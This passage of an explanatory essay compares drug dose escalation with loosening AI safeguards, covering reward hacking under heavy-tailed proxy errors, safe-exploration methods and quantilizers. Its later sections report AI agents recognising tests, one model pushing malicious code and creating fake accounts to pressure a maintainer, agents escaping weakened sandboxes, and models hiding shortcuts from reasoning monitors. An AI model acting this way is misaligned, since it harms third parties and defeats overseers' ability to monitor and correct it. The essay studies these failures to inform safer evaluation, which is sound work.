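The curves so far suggest that a small KL budget is safe and a large one is risky. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a tiny budget can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A model can then raise its average proxy score by occasionally producing an absurdly overrated answer and otherwise behaving normally.

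Suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, and a model produces such errors just often enough to add at least 10 points to its average score. The table compares the KL divergence with what the same trick would take if errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Size of error (t) | How often the model makes it | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
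| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 5 million |

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, an AI can raise its average score by occasionally giving answers that the reward model greatly overrates. The more overrated those answers are, the less KL divergence this takes. If they are no better than average, real quality does not improve. A tighter limit on KL divergence still allows this strategy, but favours rarer and more extreme errors, which testers are less likely to see. By the rule of three, testers would have to check about 300,000 answers to be 95 percent sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 100,000.

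This theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for an answer that one of these models badly overrated. The best one they found was so unlikely that using it 1 percent of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13, and this would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The heavy-tailed case may therefore be uncommon for ordinary chatbots.

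The worry is more serious for agents whose proxy is something like money. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Designers could cap the reward, but the agent would then have no incentive to limit a loss once it passed the cap. The formula of Aouad and colleagues doesn't help here either, because their theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve.

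A proxy with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps improving real quality if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. In the flattery example, the errors are small but related to quality, since the most overrated answers are worse than the good ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar relationship explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

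### Sudden changes as models grow

A more capable model may behave very differently under the same caution setting. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of various sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. Larger agents earned lower real rewards under five of the proxies, and the drop was abrupt under four of those five.

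In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the ramp and never joined. If 19 cars travel at 60 kilometres an hour and would have to slow to 50 to let one more in, merging gives an average of 50 across all 20 cars. Stopping gives 57, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. No mixture of merging and stopping scores higher than always stopping, so an agent that discovers this gains nothing by making the change gradually.

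Pan and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on extrapolating visible trends. But their experiments varied the agents' size and other measures of capability, so they do not show that loosening a KL budget causes similar jumps. Larger models also do not always exploit a proxy more. With one of the proxies in the Atari game, larger agents did better on both the proxy and the real goal. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. That is reassuring about those two models, but two sizes are too few to rule out a jump.

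A developer who installs a more capable model should therefore go back to a stricter level and loosen caution in steps again, even if the old model worked well at the current level.

### When to stop loosening

Sotorasib and the reward curves both suggest that designers should stop loosening once real benefit levels off. Suppose a team follows the gold-score curve above in steps of 0.5 and measures quality by human ratings with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of ratings it needs at each level for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain:

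| Step in d | Gain in real quality | Ratings needed at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.44 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.31 | 160 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.19 | 450 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.06 | 4,000 |

A team that requires a gain of at least 0.1 from each step would settle at d = 1.5, with 94 percent of the possible benefit and a little over half of the KL divergence at the peak. The team would need thousands of ratings to show that the last step helped at all. Amgen had the same difficulty with 209 patients, and 960 milligrams stayed on the label. AI designers can avoid that outcome by returning the system to the stricter setting unless they can show that the looser one brings a worthwhile gain.

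The rule also needs a minimum level of benefit. TurnTrout's agent does nothing useful below R = 2, so a team that stopped as soon as benefit failed to rise would never get that far.

Even with such a minimum, the team can learn that benefit has levelled off only by taking one step too many. If that step might cause a catastrophe, the team should stop at a target set in advance, as the Rennes investigators could have done. Stopping there gives up any extra benefit beyond the target, but that benefit is often small when the curve flattens near the top.

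Both rules depend on measuring real benefit. Doctors can at least measure how long patients live, but they still have trouble with measures that depend on judgement. In a later sotorasib trial, more patients dropped out early from the group on the older drug, and the FDA worried that investigators may have favoured sotorasib when judging whether tumours had grown. Its advisers voted ten to two that the results could not be interpreted.

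AI designers often have only the softer kind of measure. Raters may prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, and a gold reward model also makes errors. For some tasks, designers can wait for a result that is hard to fake, such as whether a software patch still works six months later. For others, they can use blind checks of random samples, but they must keep those scores out of training, since a score used in training becomes another proxy. But if the system gives advice whose effects take years to appear, designers may have no good measure. They would then have no evidence that a looser setting helps anyone, and a rising proxy score would not justify trying one.

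## Safe Bayesian optimization and quantilizers: steps that carry a guarantee

Stopping once benefit levels off does not limit the harm of the last step, and overdose control limits it only if the investigators' prior and assumed curve are sound. Some machine learning methods come with a proof that a looser setting will keep harm within a stated limit. Each proof depends on an assumption that designers must justify before the first step, such as how quickly harm can change between settings or how much harm the base policy does.

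### Moving only to neighbours of a safe setting

Bayesian optimization is a way to search for the best setting of a system when each test is expensive. A statistical model predicts the result at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, added a safety rule to this search. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from at least one setting that the designers already know to be safe. It adds a new setting x′ only if some safe setting x satisfies

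ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound on the safety score at x, d is the distance between the two settings, and h is the lowest acceptable score. L is the smoothness constant, the most the true score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a team scores safety as the percentage of tasks that an AI system completes without an incident. The team requires at least 90 and believes that the score changes by at most 4 points per level of its ladder. It starts at level 1:

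| Level tested | Estimated score | Lower bound | Lower bound minus 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 ± 3 | 95 | 91 | Level 2 allowed |
| 2 | 96 ± 2 | 94 | 90 | Level 3 allowed |
| 3 | 93 ± 2 | 91 | 87 | Level 4 not allowed |

More tests at level 3 would not help. Even if the team knew the score there was exactly 93, subtracting 4 would leave 89. Level 4 might score 92, but the team would never test it. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only to get close to the best setting that a chain of safe steps can reach, which may not be the best setting overall.

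Rearranging the rule gives the largest allowed step, (ℓ − h)/L. This allows a step of 1.25 levels from level 1, 1 level from level 2 and 0.25 levels from level 3. The steps shrink as the system approaches the limit, as the French committee thought the dose steps in the Rennes trial should have.

From the safe set, SafeOpt picks out the settings that might be the best or might show that other settings are safe, and it tests the most uncertain of these. If the assumptions hold, the probability that all the settings tested during the run are safe is at least 1 − δ, where the designers choose δ. The total risk therefore stays at or below δ however many steps the run takes.

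However, the guarantee covers only the average score at each setting. A level where 93 percent of tasks pass without incident is safe by the team's definition, even if one of the other tasks ends in a catastrophe. The team could score catastrophes separately and require that 99.9999 percent of tasks avoid one, but it would then have to measure that score to within one in a million, which takes millions of tasks.

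Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, where a film was "safe" if the user rated it above the average of all ratings. An algorithm without the safety rule soon recommended films below this threshold, but SafeOpt did so very rarely. Results were similar with data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries.

### Ten weeks with one patient

The same research group then used a successor, StageOpt, to choose treatment settings for a person. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), splits the search into two stages. The first expands the safe set as far as possible, and the second looks for the best setting inside it. Doctors can therefore use the first stage to check only whether a treatment is comfortable.

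The aim was to restore a tetraplegic patient's grip by stimulating the spinal cord through 32 electrodes. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the StageOpt algorithm chose the pattern of electrodes, while the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths exhaustively. StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

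This is a form of dose finding, but it is easier than a Phase I trial because a bad stimulation pattern causes pain, which the patient can report at once, and each result bears on the same patient's next treatment. The evidence of benefit is also weaker than it looks. Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's condition and response to stimulation did not improve over time. If ten weeks of practice strengthened the patient's grip, the later patterns would have looked better than the physicians' choice regardless of the algorithm.

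AI designers should hesitate to copy the first stage, which looks for the edge of the safe region before anyone knows whether the looser settings are useful. Searching for the edge first makes sense when the possible harm is brief discomfort, but not when it could be as serious as in the Rennes trial.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the score in the example really falls from 96 at level 2 to 86 at level 3. The team that assumed a maximum change of 4 points will move to level 3 and break its own limit. A team that assumed 10 points would be safe, but it would never leave level 1, because 98 − 10 is 88, which is below the limit. Both teams could have seen the same results at level 1, so neither could tell from those results which assumption is right.

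TurnTrout's agent is a harder case because it goes from never causing a catastrophe to always causing one. If the score drops from 100 to 0 between two adjacent levels, the correct value of L is 100 points per level, and SafeOpt can keep its guarantee only by staying at the starting level.

The confidence bounds also assume that the designer knows B, an upper limit on the "norm" of the true safety function, which is roughly a measure of how large and irregular the function is. StageOpt's intervals extend βσ on either side of the prediction, where σ is the model's uncertainty and β is B plus a term for noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that designers can rarely work out such a limit from what they know about a real system. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule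 of thumb instead, and so lost the guarantee.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. Wider intervals reduce this risk, but Fiedler and colleagues warn that very conservative ones can prevent exploration completely.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed an algorithm whose safety depends on L and a limit on the noise, but not on B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that designers don't know those two numbers either, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its own algorithm estimates the norm from data and comes with a safety proof. Estimating the norm is better than guessing it, but results from the settings tested so far can't reveal a sudden drop beyond them, so some assumption has to rule one out.

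### A ceiling from the base policy

Quantilizers need no smoothness assumption. A quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base policy's behaviour and scales it up by 1/q, so an action that the base policy takes with probability p₀ has a probability of at most p₀/q. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, which is Taylor's ceiling.

The proxy objective does not appear in this argument. Even if it gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions, the bound still holds. The next table shows a ladder for a base policy that does serious harm in one episode in 10,000:

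| q | Harm if harmful actions score no higher than others | Harm if harmful actions score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The last column gives the ceiling. Designers who know how much harm the base policy does can calculate this ceiling before they run the system at any looser level, which investigators cannot do for a new drug.

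By the rule of three, the designers need 30,000 clean episodes of the base policy to be 95 percent confident that its rate is below one in 10,000. For the ceiling itself to be one in 10,000 at q = 0.01, the base rate must be below one in a million, which takes 3 million clean episodes. Testing the system directly at q = 0.01 would take only 30,000. Relying on the bound therefore requires a hundred times as much testing, but all of it happens at the safest level. The extra testing is worthwhile when the failure would be a catastrophe, and the designers may already have some of the data if the base policy imitates people whose work was recorded.

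The bound covers a single draw from the base policy. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the probability of a harm that requires three particular decisions in a row can grow by a factor of 1/q at each decision. At q = 0.1, the combined factor is 1,000, which could raise the probability from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Designers can avoid this by having the agent draw and rank whole strategies instead of single actions.

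The argument also assumes that an action does the same harm however often the AI takes it. MIRI describes an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A trade that one investor in a hundred makes may be harmless, but thousands of copies of a quantilizer making it on the same morning might cause a crash. The records of ordinary investors would not show this risk.

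How far designers need to lower q depends on how rare good actions are. *When to use quantilization* argues that imitating the base policy is best for many reward functions, and that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions do much better than imitation. If one action in 50 is excellent, q = 0.02 is enough and the ceiling rises fiftyfold. If only one in a million is excellent, the ceiling rises a millionfold. With a base rate of one in 10,000, that would put it above 100 percent, so it would no longer provide any guarantee.

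### Choosing the limit from old records

A quantilizer limits how much more often the AI takes an action than the base policy does. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits a similar ratio but uses data to choose the limit. Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the average error on new cases within a chosen tolerance.

Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy and a new policy trained for high reward but not proven safe. For each action, they take the smaller of the new policy's probability and c times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. A higher cap c lets the system act more like the new policy.

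Suppose there are three actions, and the risky one does harm half the time while the others never do:

| Cap c | Routine action | Useful action | Risky action | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% | 8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| No cap | 10% | 60% | 30% | 15% |

Designers can estimate the last column without running any of these policies. Suppose they have 1,000 records of the safe policy, including ten risky actions, five of which did harm. At c = 5 the risky action is 8.33 times as common as before, so each harmful record counts 8.33 times, and the estimate is 5 × 8.33/1,000, or 4.2 percent. As a precaution, the method adds an imaginary record with the largest weight and the worst outcome:

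(5 + 1) × 8.33 / (1,000 + 8.33) ≈ 4.96%.

With a tolerance of 5 percent, c = 5 just passes, but c = 10 fails because the same calculation gives 7.4 percent. The method tries caps in increasing order and keeps the last one before the first failure. This is dose escalation done by calculation, so nobody encounters the looser policies during the search.

Prinster and colleagues prove only that the average loss is at most the tolerance plus a term that grows with how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. In the example, a sixth harmful record would have ruled out c = 5, so this term might not be small. The exact weights also take too much computation over several rounds of improvement, so in practice the method approximates them.

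The proof limits harm only on average, across situations and across the sets of records that designers might have collected, so it does not show that a particular action is safe in a particular case. It also assumes that the situations the system faces stay the same.

Above all, the method needs records that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless. A record whose harm takes a year to appear would be labelled harmless until then. If the records contain no harm, the result depends on the imaginary record, and the number of clean records limits how high the cap can be. Allowing some action to become ten times as common requires about 10,000 clean records at a tolerance of one in 1,000, and about 10 million at one in a million. The comparable quantilizer, with q = 0.1, needs three times as many, because the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence rather than a limit on the average.

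The experiments used much higher tolerances. In one, the algorithm chose training data for three prediction tasks and could break a constraint in at most 20 percent of its choices. It kept to this limit, and in some cases its predictions were better than without it. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. It did slightly better with a tolerance somewhat above 60 percent, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. The table above shows how a cap can help, since the useful action is more common at c = 5 than with no cap.

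An infeasible sequence wastes a little computing time, so these results are stronger evidence about efficiency than about safety. They do show that designers can state an acceptable rate of harm and let the method find the setting. Overman and Bayati's controller also allows this, but it learns from harm as it occurs, whereas Prinster and colleagues choose the cap before the new policy runs.

A cap on the ratio is also stricter than a KL budget. In the heavy-tailed example, a model gave an answer ten trillion times as often as the base policy, yet its KL divergence from that policy was almost zero. With a cap of 10, the model could give that answer at most ten times as often.

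### Pessimism and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act in its place. At each step the agent estimates the value of letting the mentor act, using models of the mentor and the world that it draws at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, and always defers if that worst-case value is zero.

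Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples. If the mentor's value is 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.4, the agent defers 15 percent of the time. If a higher threshold β makes the agent more cautious by adding a model that lowers the worst case to 0.1, it defers 30 percent of the time. Loosening the agent therefore saves some of the mentor's time.

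In return, the agent probably avoids being the first to cause an event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter's theorem puts the probability that it ever does so at no more than

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in one particular model of the world. This model matches reality until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience can refute it before the event. As long as it is among the models that the agent considers, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

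The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, and the theorem holds even for a catastrophe that nobody can recognize immediately, so in principle it covers delayed harm like fialuridine's. But the threshold must be very high. If w is one in 1,000, there is no useful bound at β = 0.95, and the designers need β = 0.99999 to bring the bound down to 1 percent. An event that is complicated to describe will usually have a much smaller w.

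Letting the mentor act alone for a while helps because it eliminates other models and so raises w. But it cannot make the agent favour this model over the true one, since both predict the same things until the event. The amount of protection depends on the designers' prior, as it does for a catastrophe in the continual reassessment method.

Designers who lowered β in steps would face a hidden threshold. The agent is safe from a given event while the relevant model remains in its set, but it may lose that protection when the model drops out. They would see no warning of this at earlier steps. Before starting, they would need a lower limit on w for the most complicated catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

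There may be less reason to lower β than the comparison with doses suggests. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any fixed β, the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, although heads earns twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. A drug at a fixed dose does not improve with practice, so an AI designer may be able to leave β alone and wait where a doctor would have to raise the dose.

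The wait could be very long, because the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent may take to match its mentor. The theorem also requires one of the agent's models to be true, and the agent is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models. The agent may still cause harm that has happened before, and the mentor may itself cause the catastrophe.

### Machine learning in dose-finding trials

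Researchers have also begun to apply machine learning to the original problem of choosing doses in cancer trials. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) replaces the smooth curve of the continual reassessment method with a sum of decision trees. Each tree splits the dose range into segments and assigns each segment a toxicity level. The model requires only that average toxicity never falls as the dose rises, so it can include a sudden jump. Lee also measures toxicity on a continuous scale, which uses more information than a count of DLTs.

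Overdose control then picks each dose. Lee compared two versions of the trees with three simpler models in simulated trials of up to 45 patients, using seven toxicity curves. The tree methods estimated the MTD most accurately on four of the seven curves. They also had both the fewest DLTs and the fewest doses above the MTD on four. No real patient has yet received a dose chosen this way. Even a model that can represent a jump can't predict where one lies among doses that nobody has taken.

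Lee's second proposal uses reinforcement learning to plan ahead. For each dose it might give next, the planner simulates the rest of the trial, assuming that ordinary overdose control will choose the later doses. It then picks the dose with the lowest expected loss. Planning ahead matters because the dose in the simulated trials never went down and rose by at most 3.5 units at a time. Over 15 cohorts of three, the dose can therefore rise by at most 49 units, so waiting now may put the right dose out of reach.

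Lee proves that, under exact calculation and some other conditions, the planner's expected loss is no greater than that of overdose control alone. The expectation depends on the model, so the guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. The loss is a weighted sum of DLTs, doses above the MTD and the error in the final estimate, so a planner could meet the guarantee and still harm more patients if it made the final estimate sufficiently more accurate.

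A cancer doctor might accept that tradeoff within limits. AI designers who used such a planner to schedule their own steps would need to set a separate limit on harm, because a schedule could have a lower total loss and still be riskier.

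## AI agents tested in 2026: subjects that recognize the test and influence each other

Dose-escalation trials, SafeOpt and conformal policy control all choose the next setting from results already observed. Those results are a good guide only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. A patient's liver breaks down a pill the same way inside and outside a trial, but recent AI agents often suspect that they are being tested, which sometimes changes their behavior. Developers also replace agents every few months, and agents that work together copy one another.

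### Agents that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model does what people intend. An AI system's recognition that it may be under test is called evaluation awareness.

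A model can consider a possibility without believing it, so the figure probably overstates how often the model was convinced. Even so, it weakens a clean result. Suppose designers run 300 episodes at a strict setting, see no harm, and find that the system suspected a test in 96 percent of them. That leaves only 12 episodes without suspicion. If suspicion doesn't change the system's behavior, the 300 clean results put the rate of harm below 1 percent. If it does, the designers can rely only on the 12, which leave an upper bound of 22 percent, and they would need 7,500 episodes to collect 300 without suspicion.

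They would also need to know which episodes those were. Anthropic's pre-release report on the earlier Mythos 5 found significant rates of test awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

Loosening the system may make this worse. A tightly restricted agent has few ways to find out whether its surroundings are real. Once it has internet access, working accounts and weeks of running time, it can check, and may become confident that nobody is testing it. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1 percent of episodes when it suspects a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't, whatever its caution setting:

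| Level | Episodes in which it suspects a test | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 4.0% |

Harm rises more than tenfold, although the caution setting has no direct effect in this example. The designers would have had no reason to expect this from level 1. Agents could also become more suspicious of being tested at looser settings, if the temptations there look more contrived, and the tests would then understate the harm at those settings.

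### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Some of the clearest evidence that agents behave differently when they recognize a test comes from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task built to tempt agents into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

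peralice calls the work very tentative, and it has another weakness. A line about measuring behaviour may remind an agent of the rules as well as tell it about the test. But the difference between the two versions is striking. A drop from 34 to 7 percent is large enough to show up reliably in about 34 runs with the line and 34 without. A drop from 57 to 53 would take about 2,400 of each, so Fable 5.1 may not have reacted at all.

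Fable 5.2 also did very well on most of peralice's other traps. It cheated in about 10 percent of runs across the benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a coding task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't built as a trap. An agent that recognizes traps would behave this way, but a single ordinary task is weak evidence that Fable 5.2 does recognize them.

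Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness of being tested affects what its models do. For Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness had shaped such a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

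An agent that suspects a test every time would still give informative results if it behaved the same way whether or not it expected one, a property cheema calls "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. That doesn't show that Claude has the property, but a serious incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that one model's behaviour did not depend much on whether it thought the situation was real.

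AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

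UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues add in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

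The same investigation shows that suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. An agent that believes nobody real is involved has less reason to hold back. This belief can be wrong even when it is reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told, in an outside partner's test, that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems.

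An agent may therefore behave better because it expects to be graded on its conduct, or worse because it thinks it is playing a game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. For a loosening schedule, that means counting harmful results in full and giving less weight to clean results from an agent that suspects a test.

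More realistic tests would help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. None of the models could reliably tell the test transcripts from real use. But those models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now old. In later tests of two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts at such sabotage. It still could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. Ivanov reports in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the testing company Apollo Research cited Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment.

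Designers can at least measure the effect in their own system, as peralice did, by running the same tasks with and without a cue that suggests a test. If the rates of harm differ, they should base the next step on the higher one. Rare harm takes many runs to measure, and distinguishing a rate of 0.2 percent from 0.1 percent would take about 23,500 runs with the cue and as many without. The comparison also measures only the effect of the cue, so an agent that already suspects a test may behave the same with or without it.

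### When the drug changes between steps

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5, when placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the agent), used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent. The rate for Mythos 5 was more than twelve times the rate for Mythos 5.2, a larger difference than there should be between two batches of the same drug.

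Models don't improve steadily from one version to the next, so the level designers had cleared for Mythos 5 may not be a safe starting point for Mythos 5.2, even though the newer model looks safer. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1, the version in between, less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An outside tester also saw it read files outside its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Overall ratings can also miss a lot. Before release, Anthropic judged the alignment of Mythos 5 roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models, though it warned of occasional reckless or destructive actions. A team relying on that comparison would probably not have expected unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

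The size of the change suggests how much an old version's record can show about a new one. Suppose 3,000 clean episodes have put the old version's rate of harm below one in 1,000. If the next version could be worse by the same factor by which Mythos 5.2 was better, the old record shows only that the new version's rate is below about one in 80. Designers could establish that limit directly with about 240 clean episodes of the new version, so they would do better to test it than to argue about how similar it is to the old one.

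Developers also release new versions faster than a careful schedule could clear them. AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, two versions later, on 9 November. A 24-week observation period for late harm that began in July would have ended around the end of the year, by which time many users would have switched to a newer version.

Sometimes developers change the model and its restrictions together. Fable's safeguards refuse high-risk cybersecurity and most biology requests and pass them to an older Claude model. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer of these blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, and they may have become more accurate. But if misuse rose after such a release, the company would have to work out whether the model or the safeguards caused it, as doctors would if they changed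 a drug's formula and its dose on the same day.

The improvement from 39 to 3.1 percent is also hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. As an extreme case, suppose that Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 stays inside the sandbox whenever it suspects one but otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92 percent of scenarios, its rate would be 8 percent of 39 percent, or 3.1 percent. Suspicion alone would then explain the whole improvement, and AISI's figure of 96 percent makes that level of suspicion believable.

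The figures from Anthropic's audits make this explanation less likely. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in only 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts. Even if all of those choices had been to stay inside the sandbox, the rate would have fallen only from 39 to about 22 percent. Opus 5.5 also had almost the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2, although awareness shaped its choices less often. So most of the improvement is probably real. However, the sandbox tests may have made the models more suspicious than the audits did, and nobody has published an awareness figure for those tests.

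In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until that disagreement is settled, a designer can use the lower attack rate as a reason to test Mythos 5.2 at a looser setting, but not to skip the levels in between.

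### Harm that drops out of the record

Doctors learn about side effects partly from what patients tell them, and a patient who wants to stay in a trial may play down a symptom. A blood test doesn't depend on what the patient says. AI developers often rely on a monitor, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

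*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the training had worked.

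This could reverse a dosing decision. Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 30 percent of episodes throughout, and the designers count only the shortcuts it mentions. They use BOIN, the interval design described earlier, with a target of 25 percent:

| Shortcuts that go unmentioned | Rate the designers record | BOIN's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | Tighten |
| 11.2% | 26.6% | Stay at this level |
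| 36.4% | 19.1% | Loosen |

The agent is equally harmful in each row. A larger cohort would make the designers more confident of the wrong rate.

Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues support this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when they made a monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Vaid also cites work in which models learned concealment even though the penalty applied only to their final actions. Not penalizing the reasoning is therefore sensible but may not prevent concealment.

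Asking the agent afterwards what happened is not a reliable check. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, so an agent can honestly report no problems after a harmful episode.

Developers can also miss harm recorded in their own logs. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access to outside systems, it found three incidents. It later realized that the search had left out some transcripts, and in August 2026 it found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but for about seven months any tally would have counted the January run as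 a clean episode.

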